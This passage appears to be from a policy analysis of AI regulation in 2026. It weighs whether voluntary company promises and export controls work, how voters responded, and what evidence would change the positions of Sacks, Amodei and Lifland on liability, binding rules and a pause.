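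Companies seem most likely to keep promises when they choose the terms and can meet them easily. There are few examples, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The first deadlines under the White House accord, on 31 December, will provide a better test.

### Do restrictions improve security?

Giving a dangerous model to defenders first has had clear benefits. For example, Anthropic's first partners used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws.

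There is no similar evidence for the export controls of June 2026. The government has not published an example of an attack that the controls prevented, and other models could reportedly do the same things.

It is also hard to show that the controls drove customers away, because Chinese models were already gaining users before the order. A restriction is most likely to help when it is brief, defenders use the time, and no equal model is available elsewhere. The June order met only the first condition clearly.

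### What voters have told politicians

Neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act after the executives' appeals in September, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) says Amodei's second essay met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Voters may have been more receptive to regulation in November. Parekh reports that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules for data centres won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But those campaigns were about data centres, and a voter who objects to one nearby may have no opinion on whether officials should inspect a model before its release. Democrats also won Congress on many other issues. The results give politicians a reason to take AI seriously, but they show little about whether voters support Amodei's five proposals.

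### What would change their minds

Sacks's position depends on liability law making AI labs pay for the harm they cause. It would be much weaker if the victims of a disaster could not recover their losses because the lab ran out of money or the courts found nobody responsible. It would also be much weaker if new companies kept entering the market during several years of frontier laws. A limit on AI development that American inspectors could verify in China would remove much of the argument about the race between the two countries.

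The case for binding rules would be weaker if labs repeatedly gave up revenue to keep safety promises and outside auditors confirmed it. Reliable tests of whether a model is safe would also weaken the case for slowing every lab, since officials could then stop only the models that failed. In the other direction, Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

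Lifland would abandon a pause if negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. He would then have American labs resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race.
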